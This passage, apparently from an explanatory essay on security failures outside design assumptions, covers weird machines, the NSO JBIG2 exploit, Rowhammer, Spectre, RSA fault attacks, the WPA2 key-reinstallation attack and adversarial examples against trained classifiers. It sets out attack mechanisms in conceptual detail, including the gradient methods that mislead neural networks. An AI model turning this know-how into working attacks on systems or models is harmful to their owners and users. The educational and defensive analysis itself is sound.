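- It may turn a password into zero, which empties the slot. Somebody who knows the password can empty the slot by fetching the secret.
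- It may give two slots the same password, which is a weird state. The store will print one secret the first time it receives that password and the other secret the second time. The second attacker can keep the other pair under a spare password that nobody else uses, and ask for it at the right moment.
- It may turn a secret into zero, which is also a weird state. The store will then print 0 for that password, but anyone can make it print 0 by sending a zero.

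The second attacker may also need to put a pair back into a particular slot. The program saves new pairs in the first empty slot, so he fills the earlier ones with dummy pairs and removes them afterwards. This takes at most 4,999 messages to fill the slots and 4,999 to empty them, or 9,998 in total, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. An attacker with the flip therefore succeeds with probability at most

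(n + 10,000) / 2^32

The argument about imitation gives this bound directly, although the paper's last inequality is looser. With nine messages, the attacker has at most about one chance in 429,000 of succeeding against the flat array, but is certain to succeed against the linked list. With a million messages, the bound rises only from one in 4,295 to one in 4,252.

The result depends on several assumptions. Dullien assumes that the flat array is secure when nobody corrupts its memory. He lists the effects of a bit flip without proving the list complete, though he says readers can easily check it against the code. The attacker can flip only one bit and can't change the registers or the program. The security property covers only what the store prints, so it allows the attacker to corrupt the defender's secret by changing one of its bits.

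Whether a bit flip is harmful also depends on the rules of the game. The paper's list omits a flip in the password cell of an empty slot. This flip is harmless in the version on Dullien's slides, where an empty slot contains two zeros and the store can only print 0. The program printed in the paper clears the password when it empties a slot but leaves the old secret in place. The flip is still harmless during the game, because the defender never fetches his secret and any leftover secrets therefore belong to the attacker. If the defender had fetched his secret, the attacker could flip one bit of the cleared password cell, giving the leftover secret a password the attacker knew.

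A correct program can still be exploitable. A proof of correctness shows that no input can lead the program into a weird state, but a hardware fault can still put it in one. Dullien calls a program non-exploitable if every weird state a given attacker can reach leads back harmlessly to a sane one. A flawless linked-list store would be correct, but a single bit flip would still expose its secrets.

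### A computer made from an image decoder

The largest well-documented weird machine was part of an attack on iPhones. NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments, could break into a phone by sending it a message that the owner didn't have to open. Citizen Lab, a research group that tracks spyware, captured a copy of the exploit used against a Saudi activist. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, analysed it with help from Apple and ranked it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen.

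The attack used JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans. A page of text repeats the same letters, so JBIG2 can store one picture of an "e" and the positions where it appears. It can then correct each copy by combining its pixels with a stored pattern of differences. Each pixel is a single bit, and the format combines them with the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. The decoder works through a file's drawing commands once, in order, and has no scripting language.

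JBIG2 was already known for an error that occurred without an attacker. A poor encoder could mistake one character for another that looked similar, and people found wrong figures in scanned invoices. Ordinary office work exposed this problem, but it would never have produced the file that NSO sent.

An arithmetic error in the decoder let a crafted file corrupt the recorded size of the page. The decoder then accepted drawing positions far outside the page, so its commands could read and change other parts of memory. The attackers still had to calculate where in memory to make their changes.

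They did the calculation with the drawing operations. AND gives 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, and XOR with 1 reverses a bit. An AND followed by an XOR with 1 forms a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of NAND gates. The file contained more than 70,000 commands that together made up a small computer, with registers, a 64-bit adder and a circuit for comparing numbers. This computer searched the phone's memory and did the necessary arithmetic during a single pass through the image.

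In Dullien's terms, a page with a false size is a weird state, the drawing commands are the instructions, and the image file is the program. Beer and Groß (2022) also call the result a weird machine, one powerful enough to load the next stage of the attack. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021.

Few attacks need anything this elaborate. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later NSO attack that also hid in an image, this time in the WebP format. This attack didn't turn the image format into a set of logic gates, and the analyst's initial guess that he would find another computer built from the format's features was "completely wrong". The attack would still count as programming a weird machine under Dullien's broad definition.

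### How common such machines are

A system is *Turing-complete* if it can run any computer program, given enough time and memory. Many systems have this ability although nobody planned it. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue, lists dozens, including the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, PowerPoint animations (if somebody keeps clicking), and a processor instruction that only copies data. In the game *Pokémon Yellow*, a player who has corrupted the game's memory in the right way can write programs by walking around and buying items.

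According to the catalogue, almost any sufficiently complex system will be Turing-complete somewhere unless its designers carefully prevent it. The examples make this plausible, but they can't show how often it happens, because people rarely publish failed attempts to build a computer inside another system. A complicated system can also still limit computation. JPEG XL, another image format, can run simple rules that would be Turing-complete on an unlimited grid, but it seems to divide pictures into squares at most 1,024 pixels wide, which severely limits what those rules can compute.

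Security researchers have also found weird machines in practical systems. Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk and lists examples in the data that describes executable files, in digital radio, and in the system that routes internet traffic. The programme of a 2024 LangSec workshop includes a case study of package managers, the tools that install other software.

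Language-theoretic security (LangSec) is a research programme on why programs that handle input contain so many of these machines. The call for papers for LangSec's 2026 workshop starts from the idea that any software that processes input is an interpreter, and the inputs are its programs. Checking an input is then much like checking a program, which is hard unless the designer has restricted what inputs can express.

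The restriction matters because inputs in more expressive formal languages are harder to check. A *regular* language, such as dates written as eight digits, needs only a machine with a fixed number of states to recognise it. A *context-free* language can have nested structures, such as brackets inside brackets, and its recogniser also needs a stack to track which ones are still open. If the valid inputs can express arbitrary programs, no method can reliably separate the safe ones from the harmful ones. This follows from Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

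Dartmouth College's summary of the theory describes a second difficulty, which arises when two programs must interpret the same message in exactly the same way, as when one checks a certificate and another relies on it. An engineer can verify that two recognisers agree if the language is regular or one of the simpler context-free ones, but no general method exists for more complicated languages, and no amount of testing can replace one. The researchers therefore advise designers to keep message formats regular or context-free.

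Real software often lacks a clear recogniser. It checks one part of an input, acts on it, and then checks the next, so the rules for what counts as valid are spread across the program. The JBIG2 decoder had this flaw. It added up sizes from several parts of the file in a 32-bit counter. The total overflowed, so the decoder reserved too little memory. A complete check of the sizes before drawing began would have rejected the file.

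Combining programs can create further gaps. *Weird Machine Compositors (2026)*, a preprint about platforms that link AI components into longer processes, argues that two stages that each work correctly can form a weird machine when one feeds the other, because the second accepts whatever it receives without checking it. The telnet flaw was somewhat similar, because the login program did not check that the telnet server had passed it a real user name.

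Language theory explains much about how attackers get into weird states, but less about what they can do there. Every message to Dullien's store is two 32-bit numbers, so a recogniser for its input language would be trivial to write. It wouldn't have protected the linked-list version, though, because the two versions accept the same messages and differ only in how they arrange their data.

Dullien thinks most programs with memory-corruption flaws are exploitable given enough preparation time. He cites several flaws that many experts dismissed as harmless until somebody exploited them. These cases show that experts can be too optimistic, but he chose them to show this, so they don't establish how often a flaw is harmless.

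### What should count as an exploit

Academic researchers often demonstrate the power of an attack technique by proving that it is Turing-complete. Dullien considers this the wrong test, because a system can be Turing-complete and still secure. A web browser is designed to run programs written by strangers, and doing so breaks no security property as long as the programs stay within their limits. Using PowerPoint animations to add numbers is also harmless.

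An attack can also succeed with very little computation. The attacker who defeated the linked list needed nine messages and no loops, and could have planned every message in advance. The JBIG2 computer was powerful enough for the people who built it, even if it wasn't strictly Turing-complete. If the decoder ran a fixed list of commands only once, the computation had to end after a limited number of steps.

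Dullien would instead ask which security property the attack breaks. A researcher can make a stronger claim by showing that an attack can put memory into any state the attacker chooses, and so breaks every possible security property. Turing-completeness does matter here, because an attacker who can run any computation and apply it to any part of memory can produce any state.

Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, agree that Turing-completeness isn't the attacker's real goal. They add that he wants attacks to be easy to program, so a flaw is especially dangerous if it lets him build large attacks from small pieces he understands. But they disagree with Dullien about weird states, and define an exploit as an attack that makes the running program do something its source code doesn't allow under the rules of its language.

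Their definition covers a case that Dullien's misses, in which a program moves from one sane state to another by a step that the intended machine doesn't have. For example, a telnet server might go straight from waiting for a name to having an administrator logged in. Dullien's definition of an exploit requires a weird state, although his proof covers flips that lead from one sane state to another.

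The alternative also has problems. If the source language assumes unlimited memory, a program that merely runs out of memory counts as exploited. But an attack that reads a password written into a C program may not count, because an attacker's code that already contained the password could have printed the same text. Paykin and colleagues acknowledge that this second result is unintuitive, and explain that nothing in the language keeps the password secret.

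Neither definition covers failures that occur because the design itself is wrong. For example, the British cash machines that paid out on re-encoded cards followed their source code and never entered a weird state.

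## Physical effects and proof assumptions that the design leaves out

A program can fail even when its design is sound and its code follows the design exactly. Every design relies on assumptions about the hardware and neighbouring parts of the system, and people seldom write down the ones that seem obvious. One such assumption is that reading a piece of data leaves all other data unchanged.

### How reading memory can change it

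A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells lie in rows, and the chip has to switch on a whole row to read any bit in it. This makes the cells in the rows on either side leak a little faster. Doing it once is harmless, but a program that does it hundreds of thousands of times between two refreshes can drain some neighbouring cells so far that their bits flip. Engineers call this effect *Rowhammer*.

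Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) gave the first detailed account of RowHammer in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. They tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and produced errors in 110 of them, including every module from 2012 and 2013. The oldest affected module dated from 2010. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) explain in *RowHammer*, a shorter summary of the work, that memory becomes more vulnerable as manufacturers shrink its cells, because smaller cells interfere with each other more.

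Operating systems keep programs apart by denying them access to each other's addresses. This design does not account for the fact that accessing one address can alter data at another. A Rowhammer attacker exploits this by reading only addresses he is allowed to read, so the operating system does not block the reads.

Ordinary programs rarely flip bits this way. In the most sensitive module of the 2014 study, an error took about 139,000 accesses between two refreshes, or one access every 460 nanoseconds. Even a program that reads one address over and over doesn't normally come near this rate, because the processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the *cache*. After the first read, the data comes from the cache, so the program stops accessing the row in main memory.

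Seaborn and Dullien (2015) used a standard processor instruction that removes data from the cache, so that each read went to main memory. Their first attack targeted page tables, where the operating system records which parts of memory each program may use. If a bit flip changes an entry so that it points to one of the attacker's own page tables, the attacker can edit that table to gain access to all of memory. A second attack broke out of Native Client, a system for safely running untrusted programs.

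In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) looked back on the 2014 paper he had co-written and stressed that anyone can produce these flips predictably. This matters because a random flip would usually land somewhere useless. An attacker can first hammer his own memory to find the weak cells, then arrange for valuable data to occupy them.

### Newer memory and graphics cards

Manufacturers have tried several remedies. Refreshing the memory more often leaves an attacker less time, and error-correcting codes (ECC) repair a limited number of flipped bits. Since the DDR4 generation, memory systems have also used *target row refresh*, which looks for rows in heavy use and refreshes their neighbours early. *Thunderhammer* (2025), a paper on hammering memory from a device plugged into a PCIe slot or a Thunderbolt port, concludes that none of the remedies is complete and that almost all slow the computer down.

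Target row refresh has to pick out the dangerous rows from a stream of accesses, so attackers began hammering several rows at once and adding decoys. The next generation of memory, DDR5, was harder to attack. *TFL* (2026), a paper on flipping bits in language models, reports that the first successful DDR5 attack, ZenHammer, worked on only one of ten modules. A later attack, Phoenix, synchronizes its accesses with the memory's refreshes and flipped bits reliably.

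Graphics cards have gone through a similar change in little more than a year. *GPUHammer* (2025) tested three Nvidia models. Hammering every second row flipped no bits on any of them. Hammering every fourth row flipped eight bits on an A6000, but none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

*GPUThor* (2026) reports 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards, on four Nvidia models including the A6000. Earlier attacks accessed the decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage, which wasted many of those accesses. The new attack accesses the decoys less often and uses longer patterns that escape the memory's protection across several refreshes.

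The number of bit flips therefore depends on the attack as much as on the card. A tester who stopped after hammering every second row would have thought the A6000 was safe, and the eight flips found in 2025 were a poor guide to how many a better pattern could cause. The absence of flips on the A100 and the RTX 3080 may likewise reflect the attack used, although different memory could also explain it, at least for the A100.

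*GPUThor* also describes the first working Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards with ECC switched on. A typical error-correcting code corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. Random flips rarely land twice in the same block, but an attacker can concentrate flips in one block by hammering the rows around it. *GPUThor*'s double and triple flips exceeded what the code could correct, which made it practical to crash the system or gain extra privileges.

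### What a processor leaves behind after a wrong guess

Spectre is a flaw in the design of most modern processors. It exploits speculative execution, which these processors perform constantly, whereas Rowhammer requires conditions that ordinary programs rarely create. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero and a group led by Paul Kocher discovered Spectre independently and disclosed it in January 2018.

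A processor may have to wait around 100 nanoseconds for data from main memory, long enough to carry out hundreds of instructions. If a program's next step depends on that data, the processor guesses the step based on what happened before and carries on. This saves time when the guess is right. Otherwise, the processor discards the results and restores its registers and memory to what they would have been without the guess. The processor's manual guarantees only the state of the registers and memory, and data fetched during the wrong guess can stay in the cache.

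Imagine a service that holds a list of 16 numbers. It accepts a position, checks that the position is within the list, reads the number there, and uses it to look up an entry in a second table with 256 entries. An attacker on the same computer can read the second table and wants to learn a secret byte stored elsewhere in the service's memory. He proceeds as follows:

1. He sends many valid positions, so that the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
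2. He makes sure that neither the length of the list nor any entry of the second table is in the cache.
3. He sends a position far outside the list, at the address of the secret byte. Suppose its value is 83.
4. While the processor waits for the length of the list, it guesses that the check will succeed, reads the 83, and fetches entry 83 of the second table.
5. The check fails. The processor discards the results, and the service returns an error.
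6. The attacker times how long he takes to read each of the 256 entries. Entry 83 comes back much faster than the rest, because it is already in the cache.

The service's check is correct, and the service never returns anything from outside the list. But the processor's manual doesn't mention that the time a read takes can depend on instructions that officially never ran.

Processors had guessed in this way since the 1990s, and they guessed wrong many times every second. The data left in the cache made some later reads faster but never made a program give a wrong answer. Engineers test a processor mainly by checking that programs produce the right results, and such tests could not have revealed the problem. The login form that leaked a password through its response time had a related flaw, but a programmer could see its cause in the code. The code in the Spectre example would never read the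 secret if the processor worked as its manual describes.

### One wrong signature gives away the key

Kocher found that precise timings could reveal a secret key in RSA, a widely used method for signing and encrypting messages. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) later found in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* that arithmetic errors could reveal it too.

RSA uses a public number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and a public exponent e. The signature of a message x is a number S such that S^e leaves remainder x when divided by n. Anyone can check a signature, but as far as anyone knows, producing one requires the secret primes. In practice, n has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows how to factor it in a reasonable time.

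In a small example, n = 55 (5 × 11) and e = 3. The signature of the message 7 is 28, because 28³ = 21,952, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55.

Most programs calculate the signature's remainder for each prime separately and then combine the two using the Chinese remainder theorem. Each remainder takes an eighth of the time needed to calculate the signature directly, because it needs half as many multiplications, and the numbers are half as long, so each multiplication takes a quarter of the time. The two together take a quarter of the time. Suppose an error changes the remainder for 11 from 6 to 7, a change of one bit (110 to 111 in binary).

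| | Remainder for 5 | Remainder for 11 | Combined signature | Result of checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 6 | 28 | 7 |
| With the error | 3 | 7 | 18 | 2 |

The two signatures still leave the same remainder when divided by 5 but different remainders when divided by 11, so their difference, 28 − 18 = 10, is a multiple of 5 but not of 11. The greatest common divisor of 10 and 55 is therefore 5, and dividing 55 by 5 gives the other prime, 11. The attacker can now sign anything. Finding a greatest common divisor is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but factoring such numbers is slow.

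Boneh and colleagues credit Arjen Lenstra with noticing that the attacker needs only the message and the faulty signature, not the correct one. Checking the faulty signature, 18, gives 2 instead of the message, 7. The greatest common divisor of 7 − 2 and 55 is again 5.

An error like this does almost no harm when nobody is looking for it. The recipient checks the signature, gets 2 instead of 7, and rejects it, and the sender signs the message again. If a busy server makes such an error once in a billion signatures, its owner may never notice.

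An attacker who collects the server's signatures and tests each wrong one needs to succeed only once, because the key doesn't change between signatures. Any error, however large, will do if it affects only one of the two halves. The attacker may not have to cause it, since a design fault in the chip, a power glitch, heat or static electricity can also produce errors. Boneh and colleagues point out that a single faulty certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites, could expose the authority's private key.

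Their attack was theoretical at the time. They knew of no published experiments, and they thought that causing useful errors in a smartcard would probably cost more than it was worth, because most cards have sensors that detect tampering. Programs that calculate the signature directly are also vulnerable, but to a less practical attack that needs about 1,000 faulty signatures for a 1,024-bit n.

The remedy is to check each signature before releasing it. In the example, the program would find that 18³ gives 2 and would not release 18. In 2001, Moeller added this check to OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, in *check the CRT result*, citing the paper by Boneh and colleagues as the reason. The check takes little computation because e is normally small.

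### How Wi-Fi failed while its proofs held

WPA2, which has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s, had proofs for its main parts, whereas nobody had proved that RSA was safe on hardware that makes mistakes. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, showed that an attacker within radio range could still read traffic encrypted with WPA2.

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network, it and the router already share a secret based on the password. They exchange four messages to set up a fresh session key. The router sends a random number in the first message, and the laptop sends one in the second. Each side then calculates the key from the shared secret and the two numbers. The router sends the third message to confirm the key. The laptop then *installs* the key, meaning it starts using it, and acknowledges with the fourth message.

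The laptop encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a string of bits computed from the session key and a packet counter. The counter starts at zero when the laptop installs the key and increases by one with each packet, so the laptop should never use the same keystream twice.

Radio messages often get lost. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the router sends the third one again. A laptop that follows the standard accepts it and installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter to zero. The laptop then encrypts its next packets with keystreams it has already used.

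An attacker can make this happen by setting up a copy of the router on another radio channel and passing messages between the real router and the laptop, but holding back the fourth message. When the router resends the third, the attacker can delay delivering it for as long as he likes.

A repeated keystream is dangerous because the encryption combines it with each packet by exclusive or, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the keystream is 0110. A packet containing 1010 becomes 1100, and a later packet containing 0011 becomes 0101. Much internet traffic is predictable, so the attacker can often guess the first packet easily. If he does, he combines 1010 with 1100 to recover the keystream, 0110, and then combines the keystream with 0101 to recover the second packet, 0011.

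Vanhoef's shorter account, also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, describes what researchers had already proved. A 2005 analysis of the four messages showed that the session key stays secret and that the laptop and router can each be sure of the other's identity. A 2002 analysis of the encryption showed that it is secure as long as no counter value repeats under the same key.

Both results remain true despite the attack. Vanhoef's method doesn't reveal the session key or let anyone impersonate the router or the laptop when they agree on a key. The theorem about encryption assumes that the counter never repeats, so it no longer applies once the counter does. The proofs had left out the moment when a device installs the key. The first proof showed that the key was secret, but nobody had proved that installing it would meet the second proof's assumption about the counter.

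Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, give three reasons why the 2005 proof could not have revealed the flaw, each sufficient on its own. The proof didn't consider the properties of the encryption. It left out every counter except the number attached to the key for broadcast messages, and it assumed that this number always increases, which isn't true of every device that follows the standard. It also treated each exchange as a straight sequence from the first message to the last, without the loop that lets a device accept the third message again.

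The standard required devices to accept repeated copies of the third message, which helped make the main attack possible. Windows and Apple's iOS refused these copies, so they were protected from that attack, but they were still vulnerable to a version aimed at the key for broadcast messages.

### A flaw that also happened by accident

Background noise can trigger the WPA2 flaw without an attacker. If noise destroys the fourth handshake message, a vulnerable device may install its key twice and reuse keystreams. This had presumably been happening in homes and offices for years, but the connection kept working, so nobody had a reason to investigate.

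Two versions of wpa_supplicant, the usual Wi-Fi program on Linux, had an additional bug. These versions cleared the key from memory after installing it, as the standard seemed to suggest, so when they received a repeated third message, they installed an all-zero key. The developers fixed this in October 2015, but according to Vanhoef, they had only considered messages lost to noise. They didn't treat the fix as a security matter or add it to older versions, and Vanhoef estimated in 2017 that half of all Android phones were still vulnerable. An attacker could also bypass the fix by sending a forged first message before the repeated third one.

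The developers had found the faulty step and understood how it came about. They judged its importance by how much trouble it caused when it happened by accident, which was very little.

### What a proof covers

A security proof shows that some property P holds for every run of a model M and every attacker of a given kind A. If the proof is correct, a successful attack on the real system has to involve something the proof doesn't cover. The system may do something that M doesn't include, as when a laptop installs a key twice. The attacker may have abilities that A doesn't include, as in Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, where Charlie was a registered user. Or users may need more than P, as with Spectre, where a guarantee about what a program returns doesn't cover how long a read takes.

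Ordinary use seldom reveals these gaps because designers base their models on what systems ordinarily do. For example, a model of memory in which reads have no side effects gives the right answer for nearly every program people run. When a proof rules out every attack within the model, attackers look outside it, so the attacks that succeed come from places where the model is wrong. Automated selection among circuit designs, with no attacker involved, has also found physical effects that no designer had in mind.

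The limits of a proof can also matter more as attackers improve. Dullien's proof for the flat-array password store allows the attacker to flip only one bit, so it doesn't cover the double and triple flips in *GPUThor*. Those flips don't show that the store is insecure, but somebody would have to extend the proof before relying on it against an attacker who can cause them.

### Whether such proofs are worth having

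WPA2's proofs were in print for more than a decade while the flaw sat in the standard, but they were still useful because they ruled out several attacks that would have been worse. An attacker couldn't work out the session key by listening to the four messages, changing them or replaying them, and couldn't impersonate the router without knowing the shared secret. The encrypted packets were also unreadable to an attacker as long as the counter didn't repeat. For 14 years attackers mostly had to guess passwords or go after something else, such as an older and weaker encryption method that some networks still allowed.

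The proofs also help explain why the repair was so small. A corrected laptop sends the same messages at the same times as before, but doesn't reset the counter of a key it is already using. Engineers didn't have to replace the encryption or the way devices agree on a key.

Later events are better evidence in favor of proofs. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures in 2017 but argued only informally that they would work, and the IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. A year later, the two researchers found attacks that bypassed both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's. Some of these attacks used a power-saving feature that lets a device sleep and collect the current broadcast key when it wakes, which few people would have thought relevant to security.

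Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included the repeated messages, the counters, the encryption and the sleep feature. They deliberately favored the attacker by assuming that any repeated counter value reveals the entire key. Without countermeasures, the model allowed the 2017 attacks, so it was detailed enough to contain the flaw. They proved that the keys stay secret and each side can be sure of the other's identity if counters are not reset and the broadcast key is deleted before going to sleep. The proof rules out every attack that fits the model, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas the informal arguments had not ruled out even close relatives of the attack they were meant to stop.

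It is less clear whether anyone could reasonably have done this before 2017. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), blamed the number of cases that arise when two protocols work together, and thought that only machines could check them. He also complained that the Wi-Fi standard was hard for researchers to obtain and vague about the order of steps. A reader replied that combining the two proofs wasn't difficult, and that somebody would have done it if the standards body had required a proof. Cremers and colleagues' experience partly supports both views. They had to turn a standard of more than 3,000 pages into a model and break the argument into about 70 steps, but a computer then proved nearly all of them without help in around two hours.

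They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover leaks through timing or other physical effects, mistakes in particular devices, or the rest of the Wi-Fi standard. They also left open whether an attacker can make a device reinstall an old broadcast key and so accept old broadcast messages again. Verified software comes with proofs about the program's code, which cover more of the device but still depend on a description of its hardware.

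One failure of this kind had already appeared when the proof was published. An attack called Kr00k exploited Wi-Fi chips that continued to encrypt and send data after a device had disconnected, which the standard doesn't account for. The proof remained valid because it was about the standard, but the owners of those chips still needed an update.

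## Why small chosen changes mislead trained classifiers

Nobody has written a definition of a cat that lets a computer find one in a photograph, so programmers train a *classifier* instead. They collect photographs that people have labelled. An automatic procedure then adjusts millions of numbers, called *weights*, until the program labels most of the photographs correctly, without anyone specifying what each weight should do.

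It is hard to say what counts as a bug in a trained classifier. The training code can have ordinary bugs. But if a correctly trained classifier labels 95% of new photographs correctly and calls one particular cat a dog, nobody can point to a step it carried out wrongly, and its developers expected it to make some errors.

Most people would agree that a change too small to notice should not change an image's label. If a photograph x has the correct label y, the classifier should answer y for every image whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most some small amount ε. A classifier fails this requirement when it meets an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier gets right whatever change an attacker makes within the limit, so it measures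 the worst case, while ordinary accuracy measures the average case.

### The discovery

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, a well-known network labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich", although the changes were hard to see.

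Chosen changes to images of handwritten digits, typically 6% of the brightness range, cut classification accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

The changes also worked on networks they weren't made for. A smaller network, trained separately, misread 20% of the digits altered to fool another network. It made no errors when the digits were altered with somewhat stronger random noise instead.

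Security researchers were finding the same weakness in other software. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) showed that an attacker could easily disguise malicious PDF files to evade trained malware detectors.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small chosen changes can mislead even the simplest classifier. They attributed this to nearly the opposite of the wild irregularity that Szegedy and colleagues' results had seemed to show in deep networks.

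That classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It answers "cat" if the score is high enough. An attacker who wants to lower the score may change each input by at most ε. He subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score down, and the total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

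Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs with weights of +1 or −1, and an attacker changes each input by ε = 0.01. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, the classifier's score shifts by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Even a shift of 10 would occur only about once in 10^23 random attempts.

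The advantage of choosing the sign of each change, rather than setting it at random, grows with the size of the image. With a million inputs, each changed by at most 0.01, chosen signs shift the score by 10,000 and random signs by about 10. Testing a classifier with random noise is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do to it.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. When they changed every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's weight, it misclassified 99%. People can read the altered digits easily.

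### Finding the direction in a deep network

A deep network passes its input through many layers, so it has no single list of weights to read the signs from. The gradient of the loss can be used instead. The *loss* measures how wrong the network's answer is, and its *gradient* shows how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. Training already uses a method called backpropagation to calculate gradients for the weights. Continuing the same calculation back to the image gives a gradient value for every pixel.

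The attacker then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. One backward pass gives the direction in which to change every pixel, whereas the timing attack on the login form found one character at a time. On handwritten digits, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The method also made a network for colour photographs classify an image differently while changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

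The gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step can fail to mislead the classifier. *Projected gradient descent* takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the allowed range. An attacker who can't read a network's weights can often run this method on their own network and fool both networks with the resulting image.

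### Where the linear account falls short

The argument's basic assumption is that the network is linear around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. The networks it studied behave linearly within small regions of the input space, and their slope changes at the boundaries. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the path between them was much less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption.

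That conclusion is fair if the assumption is exact linearity. But small changes can still add up across a boundary if the slopes on either side are similar, and the success of the one-step attack suggests they often are.

The shift is large only if training gives weight to a great many faint details that people don't notice. A larger gap is that the arithmetic doesn't explain why training would do this.

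### Training on photographs with the wrong labels

One possible reason is that the faint details help. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the training photographs.
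2. For each of these photographs they picked a class at random, such as "frog", and altered the photograph slightly until the classifier gave that answer.
3. They changed the photograph's label to match. A person would see a picture of a dog, for example, with the label "frog".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. They tested the new classifier on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

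In the new training set, photographs of frogs were no more likely than photographs of trucks to carry the label "frog". The classifier trained on this set still labelled 63.3% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

In a harder version of the experiment, all the photographs of one class got the same wrong label, so that every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "frog". A classifier that learned from what people can see would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. Both versions used CIFAR-10 and a reduced form of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

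| Training photographs and labels | Correct on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on unaltered ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier could have learned to recognise a real frog only from the slight alteration. The patterns that push a classifier towards "frog" must therefore also occur in real photographs of frogs, where they help to predict the label.

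Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but *non-robust features*. They define a feature f as any number calculated from the image. For a yes-or-no question, let y be +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose f averages 0.3 on cats and −0.3 on everything else, and an invisible change can move it by 1. The feature helps identify cats in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can lower its average on cats to −0.7, making it evidence against the correct answer.

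They also ran the experiment in reverse, rebuilding the training photographs to contain mainly the features used by a classifier already hardened against attack. Ordinary training on the rebuilt photographs produced a classifier with considerable robustness. This is evidence that the network's design alone does not explain the fragility, since the same kind of training produced a fragile or a fairly robust classifier depending on the photographs.

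Non-robust features make a classifier more accurate on the photographs it normally receives, whereas an ordinary bug makes a program worse at its job and can be removed without any loss to users. A developer who measured only accuracy would therefore want to keep these features. The training procedure rewarded correct labels and did not favour patterns that people can see. Like the timing leak discussed with the login forms, this failure wouldn't show up in ordinary use, and meeting the stated goal perfectly wouldn't have prevented it.

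### Replies to the experiment

In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations might have carried traces of what people can see, such as a frog's outline. He found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the version with random labels. It can't explain the accuracy in the version with fixed labels, where everything visible pointed to the wrong class.

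Preetum Nakkiran's reply narrows the claim further. He built adversarial examples that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others, and a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. So some adversarial examples don't use patterns that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples and are enough for the problem to persist.

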